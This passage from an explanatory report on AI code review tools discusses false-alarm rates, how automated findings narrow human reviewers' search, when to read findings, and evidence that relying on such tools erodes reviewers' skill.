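|---|---|
| F4 | Refuted. The placeholder binds the customer ID, and the injection test returns no orders. |
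| F1 | Confirmed, severity high. Page 1 returns orders 51 to 60. Fix before merging. |
| F2 | Refuted. Line 5 rejects a page size of 0. |
| F3 | Confirmed, but the fault is in lines 8 to 12. Close the connection and let the error through. |
| F6 | Confirmed, pre-existing. Moved to a separate issue. |
| F5 | Renamed, not checked. |

The words "not checked" keep F5 from being counted later as a confirmed finding. The team estimates p from the record of replies like these, and can also use them to improve the tool. In the *Level Up!* survey, 25% of developers added human feedback from reviews to the AI reviewer's instructions or context.

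None of this would reveal the missing ownership check, because the agent posted no finding about it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee. Suppose one change in five contains a serious defect, and the tool finds 55% of such defects. Leaving false alarms aside, the chance of a serious defect after a clean review is:

0.2 × 0.45 / (0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8) ≈ 0.10

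The clean review has lowered the risk from 20% to 10%. That is still far too high to skip a human review of a change that controls who can read customers' orders.

### How one finding affects trust in the next

Reviewers rarely judge each finding independently, even when the findings are unrelated. If a reviewer checks F1 first and confirms a serious bug, they may trust F4 too readily and rewrite a query that was already safe. If they check F4 and F2 first and both are wrong, they may dismiss F1 and F3 and merge two real bugs.

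The reviewer should let doubt about one finding affect the estimate for another only if the same mistake could explain both. If the agent has misunderstood the database library, its other findings about that library are probably wrong too, but this has no bearing on a finding about page numbers.

A few errors should greatly lower a team's trust in a new tool, but barely change its trust in one with a long record. Suppose a team has confirmed 84 of a tool's 120 findings and the next three are wrong. The confirmed share falls only from 70% to 84/123, or 68%. If a tool is right 70% of the time, any three findings in a row will all be wrong by chance about 3% of the time. For a tool with no record, a common method starts from one imaginary right finding and one imaginary wrong one, which gives an estimate of 50%. After three real errors, the estimate falls to 1/5, or 20%.

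Lee and See cite several studies in which trust in automation changed substantially with its capability for some people and relatively little for others. They also describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure how complacent people were about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the people who scored as more complacent detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. This was the opposite of what the researchers expected, and it suggests that a trusting attitude doesn't necessarily make someone a careless checker. These experiments predate AI code review by decades, so they are weak evidence about how reviewers react to a bad comment.

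Lee and See also conclude that trust can be fragile when it has only one basis and is steadier when it has several. If a tool's last two findings were wrong, a reviewer who also knows how the tool works and where it tends to fail can put those errors in context instead of judging the tool by them alone.

Developers sometimes accept a finding they first dismissed. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) describes a developer with 186 earlier commits who rejected an AI suggestion, then accepted it after the tool responded with concrete changes.

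### What static analysis showed about noise

Static analysis tools look for bugs in code without running it, usually by applying fixed rules. Their makers learned how people react to false alarms long before language models reviewed code.

Coverity, the static analysis company that Chou cofounded, found that a false positive rate above 30% could easily lead people to ignore a tool's reports and lose real bugs among the false ones. As trust fell, users also labeled complicated but correct reports as false, which lowered trust further. The first few reports mattered most, and if the first three or so were all wrong, people tended to dismiss the tool.

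Some users rejected correct reports because they misunderstood the code. One wrongly insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one place past the end of an array. Coverity could find concurrency errors, in which parts of a program interfere with each other, but left out those checks for years because it couldn't explain the errors to many users.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) reports that Google showed warnings from FindBugs, a Java tool, in code review but dropped the integration in 2011, partly because false positives had made developers lose confidence in it. Google now calls a warning an "effective false positive" if developers take no positive action after seeing it, even if the warning is correct. At most 10% of the warnings from a check shown in code review may be effective false positives.

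To enforce the limit, Google compares clicks on two buttons, "Please fix" and "Not useful". If the "Not useful" clicks pass 10%, the team disables the check until its author improves it. Like acceptance rates, the clicks don't show whether a warning is right. For example, about once a week someone reported that a check on text formatting was wrong, but the check was right every time. The reports stopped after Google rewrote the message to specify which format the function accepts.

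AI reviewers far exceed the 10% limit. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the agent's comments, so up to 47% would count as effective false positives. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers rejected 56.3% of reviews by CodeRabbit, a commercial agent, and accepted 36.4%. The other 7.3% started a discussion. The study identified two main patterns among rejected reviews: invalid reviews (58%) and valid ones that didn't fit the developers' practices (42%). If those shares apply to all the rejected reviews, about a third of CodeRabbit's reviews were invalid, which is close to the level at which Coverity had problems.

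Developers also ignore many AI comments that are right. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* found that 60% of valid human comments led to a change in the code, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. The tools dated from 2025 or earlier. Short comments that included code and were attached to a specific place in the diff led to changes more often than general ones.

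### Whether a tool should report more or less

The argument for reporting fewer findings is based on this history. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people will bypass a noisy tool, and they accepted somewhat lower recall to get fewer false alarms. *CR-Bench* (2026) treats the ratio of useful comments to noise as the main indicator of developer trust. By this measure, Google's limit of 10% is a ratio of 9 to 1, and Coverity's danger level of 30% is about 2.3 to 1. The ratio is a convenient target, but a comment about `tmp` counts as much toward it as one about the skipped orders.

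GrammaTech, another maker of static analysis tools, models the effect of noise by calculating the number of real defects that people recognise as N × R × f(P). N is the number of defects, R is the tool's recall, and f(P) is the chance that someone recognises a true report when the tool's precision is P. Suppose a program has 100 defects. A tool with high precision finds 50, and its users recognise 90% of them, or 45. A tool with higher recall but lower precision finds 70, but its users are tired of false reports and recognise only 60%, or 42. The recognition rates in this example are invented, and the main uncertainty in the argument is how quickly f(P) falls in practice as precision drops.

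Developers' complaints partly support the other side. In the *Level Up!* survey, 54% of developers met incomplete comments at least half the time, 53% met overly long or complex comments that often, and 39% met too many comments. So a lack of substance bothers more developers than the number of comments does. Extra findings that match no known defect may also be right, as *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) points out.

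The decision rule favours reporting more findings when someone will check them. With F3's costs, an extra finding is worth a 12-minute check if it has more than a 2% chance of being right. This threshold can be applied to Yang and colleagues' test of a more comprehensive prompt. With that prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 150 more findings per 100 reviews and named the known bug among its top ten findings in about 7 more reviews. That is roughly 4.5% of the additional findings, so checking them would be worthwhile. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 380 more findings and named only 1 or 2 more known bugs, or about 0.4%. Checking those would be worthwhile only if enough of them were other real defects, which nobody measured.

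This calculation assumes that people keep checking as the list grows, and Coverity's experience suggests that they don't. A team can get some of both benefits by having the agent post its top three findings on the pull request and keep the rest in a list that people can open. In CRBugBench, most of the known bugs that agents named were among their top three findings. Most reviewers can leave the list closed for ordinary changes, but the team can assign someone to work through it for payment or login code, where M is very large.

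## How an automated review changes what the human looks at

Reading a tool's findings can change how a reviewer searches the rest of the code, including the parts where the tool missed something. The most direct evidence is Tufano and colleagues' experiment, which compared developers who started from an automated review with those who started from the code alone.

### The experiment

The 29 participants had 11 years of programming experience on average, and all but one were working as professional developers. The researchers took Java and Python versions of six small programs, including a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game, and put 48 issues into the 12 versions. Most concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code, and the rest were functional bugs. In one bug, a number converter used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal.

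The developers completed 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions. In the first, they started from the code alone. In the second, they started from a review that GPT-4 had written from a one-sentence prompt. In the third, they started from a perfect review, which named every injected issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote the perfect reviews and had ChatGPT rephrase them, but told participants that the reviews were automated. Participants could delete, edit or add to the comments they received.

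| | Code alone | GPT-4 review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues supplied, on average | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that reviewers kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Injected issues found | Median 50% | Median 50% | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, over all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
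| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers kept 89% of GPT-4's issues on average. (The averages in the table give 81%, so the 89% is presumably the mean of each review's percentage.) These extra issues made the final reviews longer but were mostly minor. On the severity scale from 1 to 3 described earlier, they averaged 1.6, compared with 1.8 for issues people had found unaided and 2.2 for the injected ones.

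GPT-4's reviews already included 42% of the injected issues on average, so the developers added few of their own. If they had searched as thoroughly as they did without help and then added GPT-4's findings, their reviews should have covered more issues than the unaided ones. They didn't, so either GPT-4 found almost nothing they would have missed, or they searched less.

Other research suggests that such a complete overlap is unlikely. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) had ChatGPT review 179 pull requests for which people had suggested 447 improvements. ChatGPT made only 10% of those suggestions. It also raised many issues that the human reviewers hadn't, and about 40% of those were meaningful.

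The locations of developers' comments also suggest that they searched more narrowly when they started from an automated review. Each review covered about as many lines with GPT-4's help as without it, but reviewers who started from the same automated review tended to comment on the same lines. On the Java number converter, three unaided reviewers raised a total of eight issues in places where only one of them commented, compared with three for the three reviewers who started from GPT-4's review. A second human reviewer may therefore add less when both reviewers have read the same automated review.

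### How far the result carries

The sample is too small to show that GPT-4's review made no difference to detection. The paper's regression gives an odds ratio of about 1.0 for finding an injected issue, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 2.0. If half of unaided reviewers find an issue, the true share with GPT-4's help could be from 33% to 66%. The line counts are also uncertain, since one or two very thorough reviewers could account for part of the gap.

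Participants reviewed whole, unfamiliar programs of 75 to 528 lines rather than changes to code they worked on every day. They also had no record of the tool's accuracy. GPT-4, a 2023 model, received only the program's text, whereas current agents can search a repository and run code. Today's agents would probably find more than 42% of the injected issues. People's tendency to focus on code near the supplied comments may have changed less, but that needs testing.

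No one seems to have published a replication of this experiment with current models. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues still cited it as the controlled evidence against trusting automated reviews too much. *Studying Quality Improvements*, from February 2026, leaves experiments on how people and automated reviewers can work together for future research.

### The cost of checking a perfect review

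Reviewers who received a perfect automated review took 57 minutes on average, compared with 42 for those who had only the code. Neither group given an automated review differed significantly in time from the group without one, so the experiment doesn't show that automated reviews slow people down. It also gives no sign that they save time, even when every comment is right.

The participants couldn't know that every comment was right, so they had to read each one, find the code it referred to and decide whether they agreed. Reading and writing comments took them 17 minutes on average, compared with 12 for unaided reviewers. They also kept searching for other issues, and their final reviews contained between five and six beyond the four supplied. A more accurate tool therefore saves little time until its users have a reason to check less, such as its measured precision on their own code.

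Reviewers kept almost every comment in the perfect reviews, but those reviews contained no false comments, so this doesn't show that reviewers could recognise one.

More recent evidence also doesn't show that AI review saves time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* surveyed 2,590 developers, and those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests. This is only a correlation, and developers with the heaviest load may be the most likely to use AI. Yang and colleagues note that the Beko study found that pull requests took longer to close on average.

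### Why a list narrows the search

A reviewer who is given a list of findings checks whether each one is right. Once they have checked them all, the review feels finished, although they may never have asked what else is wrong with the code.

In the order list example, checking all six findings takes the reviewer to line 5 and lines 8 to 14, but not to line 2, where the ownership check is missing. Refuting F4, the SQL injection finding, may even make the missing check harder to notice. The reviewer has just established that the customer ID is safe in the query and may feel they have dealt with it. But anyone can still enter another customer's ID, because the placeholder only stops an attacker from changing the query.

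The missing ownership check is also hard to spot because no line of the code looks wrong. To find it, the reviewer has to ask a question about the whole function, such as "Whose orders can this person get?" That takes time, and the five checks in the earlier example took 48 minutes, which leaves 12 minutes for everything else in a one-hour review.

Tufano and colleagues recorded where people commented but not what they were thinking, so this explanation is plausible though unproven. Experiments on other cues show that the way code is presented affects which bugs reviewers find. Tufano and colleagues describe a study by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. In another study they describe, by Spadini and colleagues, 85 participants reviewed code with or without existing comments, and the comments helped them find particular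 types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked.

That last result suggests that a finding can draw attention to more defects of the same type. After reading F3, a reviewer may look for other connections that stay open, but F3 gives them no reason to think about access control.

Labels can also change what people look for. The eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) found that 12 participants (37.5%) applied different criteria to code labelled as written by a language model. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect fewer logical errors and more quality problems, while those who trusted it less expected more logical errors. The study didn't test automated reviews, but a label such as "AI review passed" could plausibly have a similar effect.

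### People working with CriticGPT

An OpenAI study seems to contradict the finding that automated reviews don't help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience then reviewed code from ChatGPT. Some worked alone, and others started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to.

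Other contractors compared the reviews without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred assisted reviews to unassisted ones 60% of the time. The assisted reviews were also substantially more comprehensive, meaning they were less likely to leave out a clear and severe problem.

CriticGPT did about as well without a human as with one. Contractors preferred its reviews to unassisted human ones 63% of the time, and adding a person didn't make its reviews more comprehensive. People mainly helped by removing bad comments. Invented bugs and trivial complaints were rarest in reviews by people alone, more common in assisted reviews, and most common in CriticGPT's own. McAleese and colleagues call the model's rate of such comments "still quite high".

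People didn't catch every invented bug. OpenAI's summary of its research, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), acknowledges that the people rating ChatGPT's answers sometimes made mistakes after seeing one of these bugs.

The results of the two experiments are consistent if people who start from a list of findings mostly edit that list. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments or left them unchanged, and less often added new ones, so their final reviews were about as comprehensive as the lists they started with. CriticGPT caught more bugs than the contractors did on their own, so starting from its comments helped them. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, the GPT-4 reviews found slightly fewer injected issues than unaided developers did, so starting from them did not help.

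The code in the CriticGPT study was short, with no other files to search, and the contractors sometimes didn't know the libraries it used. A developer who maintains the code would probably add more to the model's list than the contractors did. The 60% figure measures which review people preferred, not how many bugs each review found.

In a harder test, contractors saw two solutions to a competitive programming problem and had 20 minutes to pick the one that worked, without running either. CriticGPT's comments didn't help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power to spot these bugs, since producing the solutions had taken many attempts.

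### What an empty review means

GPT-4 reported no issues in the Python stopwatch program, which contained four injected ones. An empty review gives the human reviewer nothing to check, which makes it tempting to approve the change immediately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research from aviation and similar work in which people overlooked problems because an automated system did not flag them.

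An empty review shows only that the tool posted nothing. The change may be sound, the tool may have missed a defect, or it may have found something and left it out, since Yang and colleagues' standard prompt encourages agents to report only important findings. The run may also have failed before the agent read the relevant file. The tool's log can usually rule out a failed run, but it can't show which of the other explanations is correct.

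The earlier estimate that a clean review lowers the risk of a serious defect from 20% to 10% left false alarms aside. Because a tool with false alarms also comments on some sound changes, the full calculation needs the share of reviews that are empty on each kind of change. If d is the share of changes with a serious defect, the risk after an empty review is:

risk = d × (empty rate on defective changes) / (d × (empty rate on defective changes) + (1 − d) × (empty rate on sound changes))

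Suppose d is again one in five, and the tool posts nothing on half of the sound changes. If it also posts nothing on 20% of the defective ones, an empty review lowers the risk that a change is defective from 20% to 9%. If it posts nothing on 45% of the defective ones, the risk falls only to 18%. A team that seeds bugs can measure both rates by counting the empty reviews on copies with and without a seeded bug.

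The rates should cover the type of defect that matters. A tool that reliably reports crashes but seldom reports missing access checks provides little reassurance about who can read the orders. Some tools, such as Google's Gemini Code Assist, which had very low recall in CR-Bench-v2, post so few findings that a lack of findings is weak evidence about any defect. Pereira and colleagues conclude that agents should assist human reviewers and not decide whether a change can merge.

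The same applies to code that a longer review doesn't mention. The six findings on the order list contain no evidence that line 2 is safe.

### Reviewing the code before reading the findings

Tufano and colleagues recommend reading the automated review last. This keeps it from influencing where the reviewer looks, and the reviewer can still add whatever the tool found. The combined human and agent detection rate in CRBugBench depends on the human and the agent searching independently.

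The CriticGPT study offers some support for using the tool after a human review. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers that a person had already rated flawless. When it reported a problem, another person looked at the answer together with the criticism, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated such answers without any criticism, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

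The gap probably overstates the benefit. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were already more likely to be faulty, and most of the tasks weren't code. Still, the tool exposed problems that one careful reader had missed, and it hadn't influenced that reader's search.

The drawback is the time the reviewer needs to make a full pass and then check the findings. Tufano and colleagues say this order won't save time.

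### When to read the tool's findings first

The case for reading the findings first is strongest when the tool is much better than the human at finding severe bugs and the reviewer has little time. To compare reading them first with reading them later, suppose 100 changes each contain one severe defect. The human alone finds 40, and the tool reports 70, including 34 of the human's 40. The human confirms 90% of the real defects the tool reports.

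If the human reads the tool's findings first, they confirm 63 defects. Their own search is then narrower, so they find only 3 of the 6 defects that they would have found alone but the tool missed, for a total of 66. If they search first, they find 40 defects and then confirm about 32 of the 36 others that the tool reported, for a total of 72.

Searching first still finds more defects, but only 6 more, and it requires a person to review all 100 changes in full. A reviewer without time for both would find 66 defects by starting with the tool and 40 by ignoring it. Starting with the tool can also save effort when it finds a problem so serious that the author has to rewrite the change, since nobody then needs to read the old version closely.

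It is less certain that tools have such a lead on severe bugs. The CRBugBench comparison suggests they do, with odds ratios for people relative to agents of 0.45 on severe bugs, 0.59 on reliability problems and 2.70 on maintainability. But bugs that people missed entered the benchmark only if somebody later reported and fixed them, which is more likely for severe bugs. The benchmark may therefore omit minor bugs that people missed, which could make human reviewers look worse on severe bugs than they are.

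A team can settle this for its own code by comparing the recall of its human reviewers with the tool's recall on past severe bugs. The comparison has to include bugs that reviewers caught before the merge as well as those they missed.

### Asking the tool on request

In the experiment at WirelessCar, Aðalsteinsson and colleagues had ten employees each review two of the company's pull requests, one with each of two versions of an assistant built on OpenAI's o4-mini. The upfront version summarised the change and suggested improvements before the person started. The on-demand version answered only when asked. The researchers included the on-demand version partly because Tufano and colleagues had found that highlighting some lines can draw attention away from others.

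Most participants preferred the upfront version, but some would choose the on-demand one for code they knew well or when they wanted full control. One worried that the suggested improvements would leave them "a bit colored" and make them miss something else. Another expected the tool to cut missed issues from ten to two. The study used interviews and observation and didn't count the defects people found, so it can't show which of these two was right.

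An on-demand tool also depends on the questions people ask. One participant wondered whether their own wording explained the poor answers. On the order list, someone who asks whether line 9 is safe from injection will get a correct, reassuring answer. They would have to ask who can call the function to learn about the missing ownership check, and a reviewer who thinks of that question has nearly found the defect.

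One participant suggested a compromise in which the tool summarises the code, the human looks for problems, and the human then asks the tool, "Are there any further issues?" This helps the reviewer with unfamiliar code without telling them where to look for bugs. The summary can still mislead the reviewer if it repeats a false claim from the pull request's description.

Other participants wanted the author to use the tool before requesting a review. The author could then fix the simple problems, and the reviewer would start without a list of findings. Developers in the *Level Up!* study also rated moving work to this earlier stage among the most useful strategies. The author may be wrong to dismiss some findings, so the reviewer should still see the dismissed ones, but only after their own pass.

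### Dividing the work

A team can also give the human and the tool different things to look for. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), more than 95% of agents' comments were about code improvements or defects, while people also commented on testing, on understanding the code and on sharing knowledge. Developers in the *Level Up!* study likewise said the human's role shifts towards design and intent.

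Dividing the review by type of defect can leave gaps. If the team assigns security to the tool and design to the human, the missing ownership check falls to the tool, which missed it, and the human may not look for it. It is safer to give the tool sole responsibility only for types of defect on which the team has measured high recall, and to have both the tool and the human look for anything that could expose data or lose money.

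Dividing by code is simpler to enforce. The human can read the login, payment and customer data code before seeing any findings, and start from the tool's review everywhere else. Since reviewers tend to find more bugs in the files they read first, they should open the riskiest file first, whatever order the review platform shows. For the order list, that means writing down the question "What stops a customer from seeing someone else's orders?" before reading `list_orders`.

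## What reliance does to the reviewer's own skill

Relying on a review agent could harm a reviewer's work in three ways. While the agent's findings are on the screen, the reviewer may search less widely, as the experiment by Tufano and colleagues suggests. Over months, an experienced reviewer may lose some of their skill, and so do worse on days without the agent. A developer who joins after the team adopts the agent may never build that skill.

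These effects need different remedies. Hiding the findings until later helps if they have narrowed the reviewer's search, but it won't immediately restore a lost skill. Failure to learn is the hardest effect to notice because a new reviewer has no earlier score to compare against.

### The skills involved

Reviewing code draws on at least four skills. Checking an agent's findings gives practice in some of them, and searching without help gives practice in others:

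| Skill | Practice from checking a finding | Practice from searching unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing what code does | Following the path that the finding names | Choosing which paths to follow, then following them |
| Imagining inputs that make code fail | Little, if the finding supplies the input | A great deal |
| Judging severity | A full judgement, if the reviewer hides the label | A full judgement, for the defects the reviewer finds |
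| Knowing the codebase | Looking up the callers and guards for one claim | Noticing what the change lacks compared with similar code |

In the order list example, a reviewer who checks F2 traces a page size of 0 to line 5 and finds the guard. This is useful practice in tracing, but the agent supplied the value to test. To notice the missing ownership check, the reviewer has to know that the shop's other functions compare the customer ID with the login.

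One advantage of checking as practice is quick feedback. A test shows within minutes whether the reviewer read the code correctly, whereas a reviewer who misses a defect while searching unaided may not find out for months, if ever.

### Bainbridge's argument

Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper considers factory operators and pilots whose work had changed from controlling a process to supervising a machine that controls it. They take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. But skills fade without use, and people develop knowledge of how a process behaves only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. Supervising therefore deprives them of the practice they need to supervise well.

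Bainbridge was also concerned that the next generation of supervisors would lack the experience the first had gained from running their plants by hand. In code review, today's senior developers learned to notice a missing access check by reading code changes for years without an agent. Someone who starts now could spend those years confirming and refuting an agent's findings instead.

Code reviewers are only partly comparable to plant operators and pilots. An operator may do nothing for hours, while a reviewer works through every finding and often writes code too. A reviewer who is out of practice can also take another hour, which a pilot in trouble can't. But a failing plant usually shows some sign of it, while a missed defect gives no warning when the change is merged. Bainbridge's paper makes an argument supported by earlier research on operators, so it gives a reason to expect reviewers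 to lose skill but doesn't estimate how much.

### Evidence from code reviewers

No study seems to have measured how many defects reviewers find on their own before and after months of working with a review agent. The closest evidence comes from following people who review code written by agents. They rely on the agent that wrote the code rather than on a tool that reviews it.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The paper attributes the change to people growing used to approving agents' code and no longer inspecting it closely.

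The reviewers may also have learned, correctly, which of these pull requests were safe. The paper argues that the changes hadn't become easier, because their median size stayed flat, but size is only a rough guide to difficulty. Approvals also don't show whether anyone missed a defect. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, confirmed the rise in approvals but found no general decline in the language of the comments, as each reviewer's style changed in its own direction.

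*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite trend. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. Both results could be true if more of these pull requests now get a human review but regular reviewers read them less carefully.

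Most of that paper is about what developers believe. Agarwal and colleagues sampled 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label the claims in them, and built a causal model from the results by hand. Some developers claim that AI assistance makes reviewers more capable. Others say that shallow reviews teach reviewers less, and that people who write less code become worse at reviewing it. Together, the pessimistic claims form a loop in which shallow reviews produce weaker reviewers, who then review even less deeply. The researchers say their theory has not been validated, and warn that blogs and Reddit threads over-represent vocal early adopters and contain vendors' advocacy, so the theory is more useful as a list of hypotheses than as evidence for them.

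*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reports a survey in which 62% of developers agreed that reviews felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. They were split on whether review had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. The questions were about the effects of AI-written code, so the answers are only indirect evidence about review agents.

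### A trial on learning a library

The best-controlled evidence that AI help can stop programmers from learning comes from a randomised trial of writing code, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Its 52 participants were programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and could search the web. Half could also use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

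The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.010). The paper reports this as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. The text of a summary by Anthropic, where one of the two researchers works, gives average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it, but the summary's chart shows about 50% and 65%. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time.

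The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on reading code. People without the assistant ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the others, and worked out the causes themselves. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive. But it fits the division of skills above, since both groups had read code and the group without AI had more practice finding out why code fails.

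Scores also varied with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
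| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it debug or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The pattern in the last row is the closest to working with a review agent, and it has the lowest score. But only four people worked this way, and those who understood least may have asked for the most help. The researchers sorted people into these groups after watching recordings of their work, so the table can't show that one way of using an assistant causes better learning than another. The people who asked only about concepts did about as well as the group with no assistant.

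The trial quizzed people right after an hour of learning, and none of them reviewed a colleague's code, but its main result matches other research. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI help can improve people's work at the time while leaving their later unaided ability flat or reduced, depending on how they use the AI. The paper adds that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

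### Endoscopists working without the software

The most relevant evidence on losing a skill one already has comes from medicine. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Like code reviewers, they search for something easy to overlook, and software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the software, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6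 to 10.5).

The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left the doctors rushed or tired. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for unmeasured factors, such as changes in how the centres worked. In reply to critics, they described the study as a source of hypotheses, not firm conclusions.

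A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm:

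| | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the software differed significantly from its rate before. But the result for experienced doctors doesn't rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one.

The timing may explain much of the difference. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish fall could be temporary and disappear once people stop using the software. They also cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the image when the software was on. If code reviewers respond the same way, a team that turns its agent off for a day might see poor reviews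 even though nobody has lost skill permanently.

### The case that reliance does little harm

Reviewers may learn from good findings. A junior developer who has seen F1 confirmed will probably test page 1 the next time they review a paged list. The Norwegian trial offers little support for this. The less experienced doctors found more growths with the software, but they showed no clear gain when they later worked without it, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. However, that software only marks a spot, while a review agent also explains the suspected problem, which may teach more.

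Some skills may also stop mattering. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as skill reallocation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter named after the Polish study. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and focus on the other parts, as they did with calculators. The letter argues this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is missing or misleading.

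A reviewer's loss of skill does more harm when the agent misses more defects. Suppose 100 changes each contain a serious defect, the agent finds 70, and the reviewer finds 40% of the other 30, which is 12. If the reviewer's share drops to 25%, they find 7 or 8, and four or five more defects reach customers. If the agent found 98 of the 100, the same drop in skill would let through less than one more defect on average.

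Published recall is far below 98%, especially for the bugs that human reviewers miss. Before a team can conclude that unaided search no longer matters, it also needs a way to find what its agent misses, and one of the main ways is to have skilled people search without the agent.

Each of these claims would need its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Reviewers search less well while the agent's findings are visible | Show or hide the findings at random, and count the defects reviewers find that the agent missed |
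| Experienced reviewers lose skill | Assign reviewers at random to months with or without an agent, and test them unaided before, after and again some weeks after removing it |
| New reviewers fail to gain skill | Assign new developers at random to learn with or without an agent, and test them unaided after a year |
| Reviewers learn from findings | Compare unaided detection of the types of defect the agent often reports with types it rarely reports |
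| Unaided skill no longer matters | Compare the serious defects that reach customers with and without a human search |

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Safeguards can still be worthwhile if they take little time. Most of the evidence for the following four is indirect and comes from research on other kinds of work.

Reviewers can write down what they would report before opening the AI tool's review, then compare the two. Writing first gives them practice at imagining failing inputs, and the comparison shows them what they missed. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the people who had to solve problems without AI learned more, which suggests that making the attempt matters, though the trial didn't test code review.

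Writing things down can also become a formality. Bainbridge noted that some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer can likewise write "looks fine" without thinking about the code. The team could ask reviewers to write down one input they tried and one question about the change as a whole, such as who is allowed to call the function.

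Reviewers might keep their skill by regularly reviewing code without the tool. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. Van de Sande and colleagues likewise recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate records of how well people do with and without it, but neither they nor Bainbridge tested the idea.

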